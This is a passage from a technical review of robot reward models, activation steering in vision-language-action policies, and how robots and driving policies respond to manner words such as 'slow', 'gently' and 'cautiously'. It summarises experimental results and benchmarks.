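| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.47 |
| RoboDopamine | 0.45 |
| GVL | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.13 |
| VLAC | 0.08 |
| ReWiND | 0.01 |

RoboDopamine normally also receives a picture of the goal, but it did not get one here. In training on a real robot, Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward's. However, *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found that Robometer's accuracy was nearly perfect on one set of simulated tasks but noticeably lower on two others.

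Robometer was also the reward model in Luo and colleagues' experiment on wrong-drawer failures. When they repeated the experiment with RoboReward, success rose by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points. In a separate task, the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. The researchers used the untrained policy's attempts to predict which of three cube arrangements would go wrong. Training on Robometer's score raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

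Before any training, their check compares the score of an unwanted outcome with the scores of the outcomes it could replace. A developer could do the same for "cautious" by looking at how parked cars score. But someone has to think of parking as a separate outcome first, and the untrained policy has to park at least occasionally.

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward by editing each recording so that objects the instruction didn't name stayed in their original places, then scoring it again. With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The repair works because a noun identifies which objects should move. "Cautiously" applies to the whole movement, so it doesn't allow a similar edit.

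### Tests of how well a robot does a task

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods and sorts them into five groups by what they estimate: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which attempt is better, how well the current stage is going, or a mixture of these. None of the groups is defined by the manner in which the robot acts. The review also points out that a common test checks whether scores rise over a successful video, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would get full marks.

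They then tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones. During an attempt, however, the scores tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. A score that rises as the attempt continues is a poor basis for judging whether the robot moved carefully.

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of manner. It labels about 2,300 recordings for harm, repeated attempts and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. Among successful attempts, 38.9% involved some harm, a retry or both. A completed task starts with a quality score of 5 and loses 0.5 for minor harm or 2 for severe harm, and 0.5 for one or two retries or 1 for more. A robot that drops a cylinder, picks it up and installs it might therefore get 4. When people chose between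 two attempts, the score agreed with their choice 80% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

For three tasks, a reviewer also ranked 10 to 15 attempts from best to worst. Robometer's ranking correlated with the reviewer's at 0.73 over all attempts but only 0.22 among the successful ones. RoboReward's figures were 0.41 and 0.22. Most of Robometer's agreement with the reviewer came from separating success from failure. Judging "careful" requires comparing robots that all delivered the cup, and both models were poor at ranking successful attempts. The sample is small and reflects one person's judgement, but the result fits the labels Robometer learned from.

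General models have similar trouble. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 11 models given the same videos and a list of criteria. Its accuracy, averaged over categories so that common ones didn't dominate, was 89.7% for completion, 57.1% for severity of harm and 58.4% for number of retries. Guessing would give about 33% on the last two, which have three categories each. The model recognised more than 93% of harmless attempts but only 34.1% of those with severe harm. A reward based on such judgements would often treat a reckless success as a clean one.

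Harm and retries still cover only part of what "careful" means. Reviewers also mentioned speed when explaining their preferences, and the quality score does not measure speed. People also often rated two successful attempts as equal even though one included a retry or minor harm. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) includes smoothness and safety among five quality scores, but calculates them from contact records, robot movements and similar data. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a recent model, Flora-Rewarder, that can score behaviour against criteria a user writes. A user could presumably ask it to score gentleness, but its published tests cover outcomes and the ranking of attempts.

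A quality score may be safer for choosing training examples than as a reward, because the policy cannot then search for behaviour that scores well without being good. Navasardyan and colleagues trained a simulated robot to imitate recorded attempts at putting objects in a basket. With the smallest training set, the robot caused harm in 31.9% of tests when trained on the attempts with the highest quality scores, compared with 40.1% when trained on successful attempts chosen at random. Choosing by score also raised the success rate from 91.4% to 95.9%. They calculated the scores from the simulator's records of contacts and positions, so a model that judges quality from video might not do as well.

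## Steering robots through word directions inside the policy

A developer who wants a gentler robot can reward gentleness, but must then retrain the policy. Steering changes only the policy's activations, so it requires no retraining. It also tests whether a word's direction causally affects what the arm does.

### Words in the layers of a robot policy

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, which developers then train to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. The model divides the camera images into patches and the instruction into tokens, and turns each piece into a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between the vectors, then a feed-forward step processes each vector separately and adds the result to it.

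OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, outputs each robot movement as seven tokens. Each token sets one part of the movement, such as how far the hand moves up, to one of 256 values. In π0.5, the vision-language model instead passes information to a smaller network called the action expert, which outputs a short sequence of movements as continuous numbers.

The feed-forward step is a weighted sum:

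FFN(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) v_i

Here x is the incoming vector, a_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and v_i is its value vector. The value vectors are fixed after training, so the input determines only how much of each one the layer adds. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 0.5 and value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), the layer adds (3, 1).

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) interpret these value vectors with a method from research on language models. At its output, a language model turns a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Value vectors are in the same space, so the same calculation shows which tokens each one promotes. For one vector in the vision-language model behind π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, the highest-scoring tokens included "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

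The researchers sampled ten value vectors from each layer of that model and of π0. They counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. Robot training barely changed the share of interpretable vectors, even though π0 outputs only movements. A value vector for "slow" is therefore a direction already in the model, and researchers can name it from its top tokens. They don't have to choose an opposite or collect ratings, but the name alone doesn't show how the vector affects behaviour.

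### Fixing the neurons for "slow" and "fast"

To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues choose a set S of neurons whose token lists match a word, either by hand or by automatically grouping similar lists. They then replace the activation of every neuron in S with the same number α for as long as the robot runs. This changes the layer's output by

Σ_{i in S} (α − a_i(x)) v_i

The push therefore depends on each neuron's existing activation. If that activation already equals α, the replacement has no effect.

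The method was tested on OpenVLA in ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task was attempted ten times, using sets of 10 or 20 neurons at strengths from 2 to 20. On average, the arm's hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. This figure compares the two words with each other, so it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" held it back. Every matched comparison was statistically significant, but the differences ranged from about 0.1 to 1.4 standard deviations.

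In another simulated test, they activated neurons for "up" in different layers. The average displacement was 0.098 with neurons from all layers, 0.086 with those from the later half and 0.007 with those from the earlier half. The useful vectors were mostly close to the output, where a vector can affect the choice of movement most directly.

The researchers then steered a physical arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. They first fine-tuned one copy of the model on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket, with a third each carried at low, medium and high height. They fine-tuned a second copy on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model had no labels linking these variations to words.

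Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths of any condition, and activating six "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. But with the "high" and "fast" neurons, the robot behaved much as it did without steering. Activating six random neurons had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

The arm carried the penguin at the steered heights, but in the speed test it made only unsteered movements. At each moment, the researchers computed the next movement under every condition and executed the unsteered one. The comparison was fair because all conditions started from the same positions, but the test doesn't show whether an arm steered towards "slow" would have kept moving slowly or delivered the seal.

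Häon and colleagues mention "careful" as a word that could have its own set of neurons, but they report results only for speed, height and upward movement. They come closest to evaluative words in how they chose the neurons for speed. For "slow" they searched the token lists for "slow" and "safe", and three of the six chosen vectors mainly promoted forms of "safe". For "fast" they searched for "fast" and "risk", and two of the six mainly promoted forms of "risk". They activated each set as a whole, so the "safe" vectors may have contributed nothing to the effect.

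### Why only one of two opposites worked

A push towards "fast" may change the arm's speed less than an equal push towards "slow", although we might expect equal and opposite effects if the two words were ends of one axis. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal motion as fast and high, which would leave the unsteered arm little room to speed up. Suppose its hand moves 9 millimetres per step and the fastest demonstrations reached 10. A push towards "slow" could reduce this to 4, while an equal push towards "fast" could add only 1, which would be hard to detect in ten attempts. *TempoVLA* (2026) gives a related reason for such limits, that existing models inherit a single fixed speed from their training data. Its own model, trained on demonstrations at several speeds, can go both faster and slower.

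We would also expect this asymmetry if "slow" and "fast" had no common axis. The researchers activated one group of neurons for "slow" and another for "fast", and never pushed the same vector in both directions. The "slow" neurons could affect movement while the "fast" ones affect only how the model represents the word. Activating both groups at once would help distinguish these explanations, because two ends of one axis should roughly cancel out. Researchers could also subtract the "slow" vectors and see whether the arm speeds up.

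Two of the six "low" vectors also had "high" among their top ten tokens, and one of the six "high" vectors had "low". These three vectors seem to represent height as a topic, without separating high from low. Text embeddings have the same problem, in that they place opposites close together. The "low" set still lowered the arm, so its other four vectors may have been enough.

### Later tests with height and colour

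*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) tests the method on carrying height in a later version of OpenVLA. It also reports task success, which Häon and colleagues did not. At strength 10, activating 20 "up" neurons lowered the carrying height by about 7 millimetres on the two main tasks. Success on the eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%, and to 2% at strength 20. Adding "high" to the instruction raised the carrying height by only about 2 millimetres.

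The robot was nevertheless able to carry objects higher. Tcheng and Zhu trained a small change to the weights, with only 256 adjustable numbers, using a reward for height and a penalty for failure. The robot then carried the object at least 120 millimetres higher on the two trained tasks, with 92% success, and 74 millimetres higher on a similar untrained task, with 80% success. However, the change reduced average success across all eight untrained tasks to 24%.

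Another 256-number change, trained with a different algorithm, gave a better compromise between height and success. At full strength it raised the object by 65 millimetres, with 54% success on the untrained tasks. At 60% strength it raised the object by 32 millimetres, and success recovered to 93%. A single direction of change in the weights can therefore control height by degrees, as the hypothesis requires of a word's direction. But Tcheng and Zhu found this direction by measuring height, not from the neurons labelled "up".

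Steering at a fixed strength may be part of the problem. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that strong fixed steering could reduce OpenVLA's success rate to 1.8%. They replaced the fixed strength α with a controller that compares the arm's current height or speed with a target and adjusts the activations at every step. With the version trained by reinforcement learning, the arm succeeded in 73.88% of attempts when steered for height and 76.12% when steered for speed, compared with about 71% without steering.

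Babu and colleagues argue that speed is harder to steer than height because OpenVLA chooses each movement from a single image, which can't show speed. That limitation affects recognising speed more than producing it. Each output specifies how far to move, so steering the model constantly towards larger movements could speed up the arm without any memory. Smoothness and hesitation, however, depend on earlier movements. Their method selects neurons using words such as "up" and "left", and uses the controller's measurements to define what counts as fast. This is a practical way to control speed, but it doesn't show that the model has a direction for "fast".

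Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested value vectors for colour on a physical robot. The robot had learned to approach red or yellow chips when told which. The researchers kept the instruction at "Approach the chips" and activated six vectors for either "red" or "yellow" at a strength of 10, as Häon and colleagues had done. Over ten attempts per condition, the results varied and overlapped with those for six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect.

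Colour may be harder to steer than speed because the right movement depends on the scene. To approach the red chips, the model has to connect the word "red" to their location in the image, and a constant push towards "red" doesn't include that location. "Slow" can mean smaller movements wherever the objects are. One of the "slow" vectors had four action tokens, which code for movements, among its top ten tokens, so activating it could change the movement directly.

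The two robots also ran different models. In π0-FAST, the part of the model that contains the value vectors also outputs the movements. In π0.5, which Jin and colleagues used, a separate action expert outputs the movements, and the edits can reach it only indirectly. When they switched off single features in the vision-language part of π0.5 in simulation, average success fell by at most 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of about 97%. Testing "slow" and "red" in the same model would show how much of the contrast comes from the words rather than the models.

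"Cautiously" probably partly resembles both. Part of it may be moving more slowly overall, which a constant push could produce. But the model has to locate a glass to keep away from it, just as it has to locate the red chips to approach them.

### Whether one direction is enough

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Researchers name each feature based on the situations in which it is active, so it can represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

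Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, could interpret 95 of 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, but most features were tied to particular recordings or scenes. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled features classified 97% of features this way for π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, 89% for π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, and over 99% for OpenVLA. DROID is a larger and more varied set of real recordings. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few labels, but more varied training data did produce more general features.

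Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two of the general features. One is normally active when the hand is above an object and about to grasp it. Strengthening it made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. The other is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case hitting the basket. An observer might call the hovering robot "hesitant" or "cautious", although the feature represents a stage of the task. If researchers looked for a "cautious" direction by asking people to rate steered robots, they could pick this feature by mistake.

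Jin and colleagues strengthened individual features in π0.5's action expert by 50%. One feature made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher than usual on one task, and another made it lift the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on a different task, with no failures in either case. So a single direction can be enough to change a graded behaviour such as lifting height. But the researchers had selected neither feature for a connection with the word "high", and had drawn the first at random as part of a control group.

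Steering with a single feature also can't show whether the robot has changed its manner or is replaying a memorised movement. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the model while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a similar test on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording, and the arm still released its grip at the old position in all 50 attempts.

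In the penguin experiment, the training data included low, medium and high paths to the same basket, so the "low" neurons might have either lowered the arm's motion in general or selected low paths memorized from training. Trying to steer the arm below the lowest demonstrated path, or moving the basket, would help distinguish these possibilities.

Grant and colleagues also found that a representation can look accurate but lack information the robot needs. π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time, each with its own vector. When the researchers averaged these vectors before applying a sparse autoencoder, its output still captured over 95% of the variation. But when the robot acted on this output, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. According to the researchers, averaging removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

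*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) represents each feature with a block of several directions, usually three, instead of one. A block can represent a curve or surface. When a feature follows a curve, steering along a single direction can leave the curve, even if that direction puts everything in the right order. Suppose a model represents slow motion at (0, 0), medium at (1, 1) and fast at (2, 0). The direction from slow to fast is (1, 0), and it ranks the three correctly. But adding (1, 0) to slow motion gives (1, 0), which is not where the model represents medium speed, so it is unclear what the robot would do.

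In that paper's tests, blocks worked better than single directions for some purposes. The researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited its representation of the object's name to redirect it to another object. The robot completed the redirected task in 93.3% of 60 attempts with blocks and in 75.0% with single directions. The gap was small for the position the robot was reaching towards, where one direction reproduced 98.2% of the change that the researchers got by copying all the activations at that point, and one block reproduced 99.7%. Single directions transferred better to new scenes when the researchers edited the model's representation of what was in the image, though the edit needed more of them.

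These tests concern objects and positions. For "slow" and "high", the available results suggest that one direction can sometimes change behaviour by degrees, but only within a limited range, and not reliably when the direction is chosen from the word alone. "Cautious" combines several measures, so a block with one dimension for speed and another for distance might suit it better, though this has not been tested.

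### Small changes in representation, large changes in action

The distance between two representations is a poor guide to how differently a robot will act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by changing the instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings. They replaced a word with a synonym, named an object that was not in the scene, or reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right".

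They estimated each layer's effect by restoring its original activations while the model still had the altered instruction. The more this changed the error in the predicted movement, the more that layer mattered. They also compared the original and altered activations using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities.

In GR00T, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on movement, especially through the early layers, but CKA hardly changed. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have similar vectors, as opposites often do. The rest of the network can still be very sensitive to the small difference between them. For example, if it multiplies changes along one axis of the vector space by 50 and ignores changes along another, a shift of 0.1 along the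 first changes the output by 5, while a shift of 2 along the second has no effect.

CKA subtracts the average from each set of vectors, so it would stay at 1 if every vector moved by the same amount in the same direction. It could therefore partly miss a consistent "left-to-right" direction. The study also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that reversed words change the movement but not that the robot would go the other way. In π0.5, the researchers did not clearly find the same mismatch. The fast approximation they used for most estimates was also unreliable for that model, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the exact method, compared with 0.95 for GR00T.

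For evaluative words, this means that "gently" and "roughly" could have nearly identical vectors and still produce different movements, or very different vectors and produce similar ones. Only the robot's behaviour can show whether the two words differ in effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that steering changes the action, while the physical state determines how that action moves objects. The same downward movement may be harmless high above the table but crack a glass just above it.

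### How training changes a direction

Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a value vector can shift across models, tasks and time, so a vector that matches "up" in one context may behave differently in another. Tcheng and Zhu tested a model that had been trained further for success on LIBERO tasks, so such a shift is one possible reason its "up" neurons failed.

A group of neurons can also mix behaviours that people would judge very differently. Häon and colleagues give the example of "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". When Jin and colleagues replaced activations in OpenVLA's early layers with slightly inaccurate copies, the robot arm's movements often shrank to almost nothing. The camera image then stopped changing, so the model kept producing the same tiny movements. A test that measured only average displacement would record this as successful steering towards "slow". Counting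 completed tasks as well would distinguish a stuck robot from a careful one.

Häon and colleagues compared the value vectors of π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID. The largest changes were almost all in action tokens, while common words from the instructions appeared about 1.2 times as often as before. The words attached to value vectors therefore mostly remained. But Häon and colleagues did not test whether the same vectors still had the same effect on movement, and they say they don't yet fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering.

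Xu and colleagues, whose action representations became harder to match to instructions during training, also found that the representations were no longer clearly grouped by task after fine-tuning. Swann and colleagues found that features became active in a smaller share of recordings as fine-tuning continued, which suggests that they became more specific. The change was small, with their classifier's median estimate of the probability that a feature was general falling from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. The median was 0.206 in a model trained with "knowledge insulation", a method that keeps robot training from overwriting the vision-language model.

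These results are compatible because value vectors are part of the weights, while activations depend on how the model uses them. A fine-tuned policy may keep a vector for "slow" but rarely activate it when the instruction contains that word. Steering supplies the missing activation. This could explain why steering the "slow" neurons affected the arm more than including the word "slow" in the instruction did.

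To measure drift in an evaluative word, researchers would need its direction and the behaviour it produces at several stages of training. *VLA-Trace* (2026) compares representations between training stages using CKA, an overall score that can't show whether one particular direction has moved. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) comes closer, but in text models. It measured directions for seven concepts, including sycophancy and power-seeking, before and after further training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, moved several of the directions and made the concepts harder to separate. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers largely preserved the directions. Larger shifts went with larger changes in behaviour. Robot policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning, so their directions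 may be at similar risk.

Developers can try to preserve the link between words and movement during training. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) keeps a robot model's representations close to those of the original vision-language model and also trains it to match six directions of motion with the right words. On altered LIBERO tasks, this model succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same approach might work for "gently", but labelling movements as gentle would require an agreed measure or human raters, while a program can label a movement as "left" from the arm's position alone.

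## Giving manner words as instructions, and whether they transfer

In a simulated world, researchers can define a manner word themselves, which gives them an agreed measure of it. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) does this for "cautiously". In its benchmark, gSCAN, an agent receives a written command and a grid of coloured shapes, and has to output a sequence of actions, such as walking one cell, turning left or pushing an object.

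### An exact definition of "cautiously"

In gSCAN, "cautiously" means looking both ways before each step. The agent turns left, right, right again and left, which brings it back to its original heading, and then moves one cell. Walking three cells straight ahead therefore takes 15 actions instead of 3. "Hesitantly" means staying put for a moment after each step, and "while spinning" means making a full turn at each step.

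Ruis and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 300,000 demonstrations and counted an answer as correct only if every action matched. The network got 97.7% of commands right when only the arrangement of the grid was new. When it had to learn "cautiously" from 1, 5, 10 or 50 examples, it got 0%, 0.47%, 2.04% and 4.63% of the test commands right, respectively.

All-or-nothing scoring penalises long sequences. A network that chose each action correctly 95% of the time would complete the three-cell walk 86% of the time when walking normally and 46% when walking cautiously. But 46% is about ten times the best score, so the scoring explains little of the failure.

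Another test measured whether the network could combine an adverb and a verb it had learned separately. Its training data included 66,229 examples with "while spinning" and 68,700 with "pull", but none with both. It got 22.7% of the combined commands right. A second method, which creates extra training examples by swapping words that occur in similar contexts, got 11.8%. The researchers had not expected it to help, because an adverb changes the whole sequence of actions in a way that depends on the grid.

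gSCAN also tests a gradable adjective, "small", which depends on a comparison class. A circle of size 2 is the small one if the other circles are larger. The researchers removed every training example in which "small" referred to a circle of that size, then tested the network on exactly those cases. It succeeded in 35% of them. When the command also named a colour, it succeeded in 53%, about what it would get by choosing at random between the two circles of that colour. The network had apparently linked "small" to particular sizes. A policy that learned "cautious" only on motorways could link it to particular speeds in the same way.

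These networks learned English only from gSCAN's commands. Current robot policies start from models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, so they may need fewer examples to learn "cautiously".

The exact definition also leaves out most of what people mean by "cautiously". The agent looks both ways even in an empty grid where nothing could hit it. Looking gives it no information, because the network receives the complete grid at the start. The definition doesn't allow degrees either, so a sequence that skips one look is wrong, and "more cautiously" has no meaning. gSCAN can therefore test whether a network applies a rule for manner in new situations, but the rule has little to do with avoiding harm.

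### Telling a robot how to carry out a task

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish "what-level" instructions, which name the task ("put the carrot on the plate"), from "how-level" instructions, which specify how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). They tested five vision-language-action models (VLAs) in a simulation of one robot arm, on tasks such as putting a spoon on a towel. Three were general models, and two had special training to follow instructions better.

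When a robot failed, the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video of the attempt and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right, to line it up with a spoon's handle. The researchers then restarted the robot from the same position and either added the correction to the instruction, added a version with the opposite advice, or kept the instruction and changed only the random seed, which controls random variation in the robot's movements. The table shows how many failed attempts then succeeded.

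| Change | General models (390 failures) | Instruction-following models (294 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed only | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| Inverted correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |

Plain retries did best for every model, and no model did significantly better with corrections than with inverted corrections. If the robots had used the advice, corrections should have done best and inverted corrections worst.

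Across the five models, corrections rescued 10.2% of failures, while a retry rescued 20.9%. Adding a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed rescued 19.7%, so the longer instruction does not explain the gap. Poor corrections are not the main reason either. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 identified the cause of the failure, and a robot could have carried out all 50. The content of the corrections seems to have disrupted the robots' behaviour without guiding it. This fits the earlier result that adding words such as "slow" to an instruction changed an arm's movement less than steering did.

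Park, Kim and colleagues suspected the training data. In common robot datasets, one instruction covers a whole episode, in which the arm approaches, grasps and carries the object, so the model gets little chance to learn how words should change a movement. To test this, they kept the recordings and changed only the text. They divided each episode into segments, and a language model wrote a sentence for each one, based on existing annotations such as "move left" or "close the gripper". This produced 272,662 sentences for 43,771 episodes.

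They then measured whether the arm moved in the direction a correction specified. For each failed episode, they compared the arm's path under the correction with its path under the opposite correction. For the correction "right", the first path should lie further to the right. Chance is about 50%. The original models passed this test in 53.5% of episodes, and models with the same extra training but the old instructions passed in 52.7%. Models trained on the new sentences passed in 84.4%.

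Task success did not improve reliably. With the new training, corrections rescued 12.1% of failures, compared with 14.4% for retries and 9.6% for inverted corrections. One possible reason is that "further right" doesn't specify a distance. In one of the retrained models, the paths under opposite corrections typically differed by 4.3 centimetres, which could easily carry a gripper past a spoon's handle.

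The researchers also built a harder benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, in which only the instruction contains the information the robot needs. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. In the other two, the instruction says which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. Even the retrained models passed over the barrier in every successful attempt. In their successful attempts at the other two tasks, they grasped the correct end of the carrot 35% of the time and chose the correct half of the towel 44% of the time. A robot that ignored the instruction would average 50%.

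The new training sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned the side of approach, the part of an object or the far half of a surface. The models learned to respond to the kind of content in those sentences, but this did not transfer to other kinds.

None of these tests used "gently" or any other word for speed or force. The gap is considerable, because a camera can show whether a gripper moved right, but not how hard it pressed. The annotations behind the new sentences recorded only directions and gripper actions, so they gave the language model little basis for writing "gently". Researchers could still test such words by comparing opposite instructions, running the same scene with "gently" and with "roughly" and checking whether contact forces are lower with "gently". Judging by SIMPLER-IN, a model would probably need training text that describes force to pass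 this test.

### When the scene already gives away the instruction

A policy doesn't need to learn from words if it can infer the task from the camera image. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested a policy without instructions. Across 24 simulated household tasks, the policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one that received instructions.

Instructions matter more when a scene allows more than one task. In another benchmark, LIBERO, three of the four task sets pair each scene with a single task. On these sets, the policy without instructions succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, close to the 92.0% to 98.8% for the policy with them. In the fourth set, the same scene could require putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the policy succeeded 9.8% of the time without instructions and 97.4% with them. So the usual training can teach a policy to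 use words when the image doesn't determine the task.

Lian and colleagues explain this with mutual information, the measure that Li, Jangir and colleagues applied to verbs. If ℓ is the instruction, a the action and v the image, then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much we learn about the instruction from the action once we know the image, and the right side is how uncertain we are about the instruction given the image alone. If a scene containing a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too.

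The same reasoning applies to manner words. If every recording with a glass has the instruction "carry it gently" and every recording with a tin has "carry it", a policy can learn to be gentle with glasses and ignore the word "gently". It would appear to understand the word until someone asked it to carry a tin gently. To prevent this, the data should include both gentle and ordinary recordings of the same objects, labelled to distinguish them.

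LangForce itself changes the training objective to reward actions that make the instruction easier to guess. It maximises

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

Suppose the image alone gives the correct instruction a probability of 50%, and also knowing the action raises it to 90%. The gain is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the image already makes the instruction certain, no action can produce a gain, so the method still needs some ambiguity in the data. It raised the average success rate across four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%.

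LangForce was also one of the two instruction-following models that Park, Kim and colleagues tested. Corrections fixed 6.0% of its failures, while retries fixed 9.5%, and its movements matched the specified direction in 48.0% of episodes. Better performance on named tasks therefore did not make it follow advice about how to move. Its training data contained few such instructions, and changing the training objective doesn't add any.

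### Driving styles from thresholds, scripts and a model's judgement

In driving research, policies told to drive aggressively usually go faster than policies told to drive conservatively, but what this shows about the words depends on how the researchers defined them.

In *Drive My Way*, the definition is a set of numbers in a reward. The policy receives an instruction and learns from

R = w_s · R_safety + w_e · R_efficiency + w_c · R_comfort

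The safety term is 1 if the time to a possible collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. The efficiency term is exp(−α|v − v_pref|), where v is the car's speed, v_pref is a preferred speed and α sets how quickly the reward falls. If α is 0.5 per m/s, a car travelling at 6 m/s gets an efficiency reward of 1 if the preferred speed is 6 m/s and 0.37 if the preferred speed is 8 m/s.

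The language model GPT-5 proposed the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each style and traffic situation, within set bounds, and experts then reviewed them. The numbers for each style therefore depend on the situation, which serves as a kind of comparison class. Each of the 20 situations has nine instructions, covering three styles at three levels of directness, so "I'm in a rush" can stand for "aggressive". The policy learned to connect indirect phrases with a style, but GPT-5's proposals and the experts' review determined what each style required.

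Those decisions accounted for most of the difference in speed between driving styles. With instruction-dependent weights, the car averaged 6.18 m/s under conservative instructions and 7.72 m/s under aggressive ones. The researchers then trained a version with the same weights for every style, so that only the instructions and the collision and comfort thresholds varied. Its averages were 7.75 and 7.86 m/s.

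The human ratings are harder to interpret. The five evaluators, who knew which style each clip was supposed to show, rated *Drive My Way* between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10. They rated SimLingo, the driving model it builds on, between 6.0 and 7.6, although SimLingo's speed hardly changed with the instruction. The evaluators may have seen the style they expected, even when the driving was similar across styles. Their criteria also included smoothness and perceived safety, so a better driver could score higher without expressing the style more clearly.

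*PersonaDrive* defined its driving styles through instructions to human drivers. Fifteen people drove routes in a simulator three times each, in random order. The conservative instructions were to aim for 10 to 15 mph on ordinary streets and 25 to 35 mph on highways, and to yield whenever possible. The neutral instructions were to drive safely and lawfully at a reasonable speed. The aggressive instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to behave aggressively, for example by tailgating and cutting off merging cars.

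Over the 55 routes, mean speeds were 9.8 mph under the conservative script, 13.2 under the neutral one and 17.5 under the aggressive one. Unlike StyleDrive, which labels ordinary drives after the fact, these recordings show the same person driving the same road in three styles. Researchers testing for a shared direction would need clips that differ only in caution, and these come close. But the script included a target speed, so the speeds are weak evidence of what people ordinarily mean by "conservative".

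In the recordings, people were stationary for 14.6% of the time under the conservative script and 19.8% under the aggressive one, perhaps because they reached red lights and queues sooner when driving aggressively. A measure that treated standing still as caution would wrongly rank the aggressive drives as more cautious.

The style word only selects one of three databases of human driving, and the policy never receives the word. At each step, the system finds two recorded moments in that database that resemble the current scene, and the policy uses them as examples. In one test, the aggressive version overtook a cyclist at almost 19 m/s, while the conservative version followed at 1 to 3 m/s until the lane was clear.

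| Mean speed (m/s) | Conservative | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People following the scripts | 4.4 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| *PersonaDrive* | 5.05 | 5.52 | 6.05 |
| *Drive My Way* | 6.18 | 6.34 | 7.72 |
| *Drive My Way*, same weights for all styles | 7.75 | 7.66 | 7.86 |
| SimLingo with the style's name | 7.21 | 7.37 | 7.66 |

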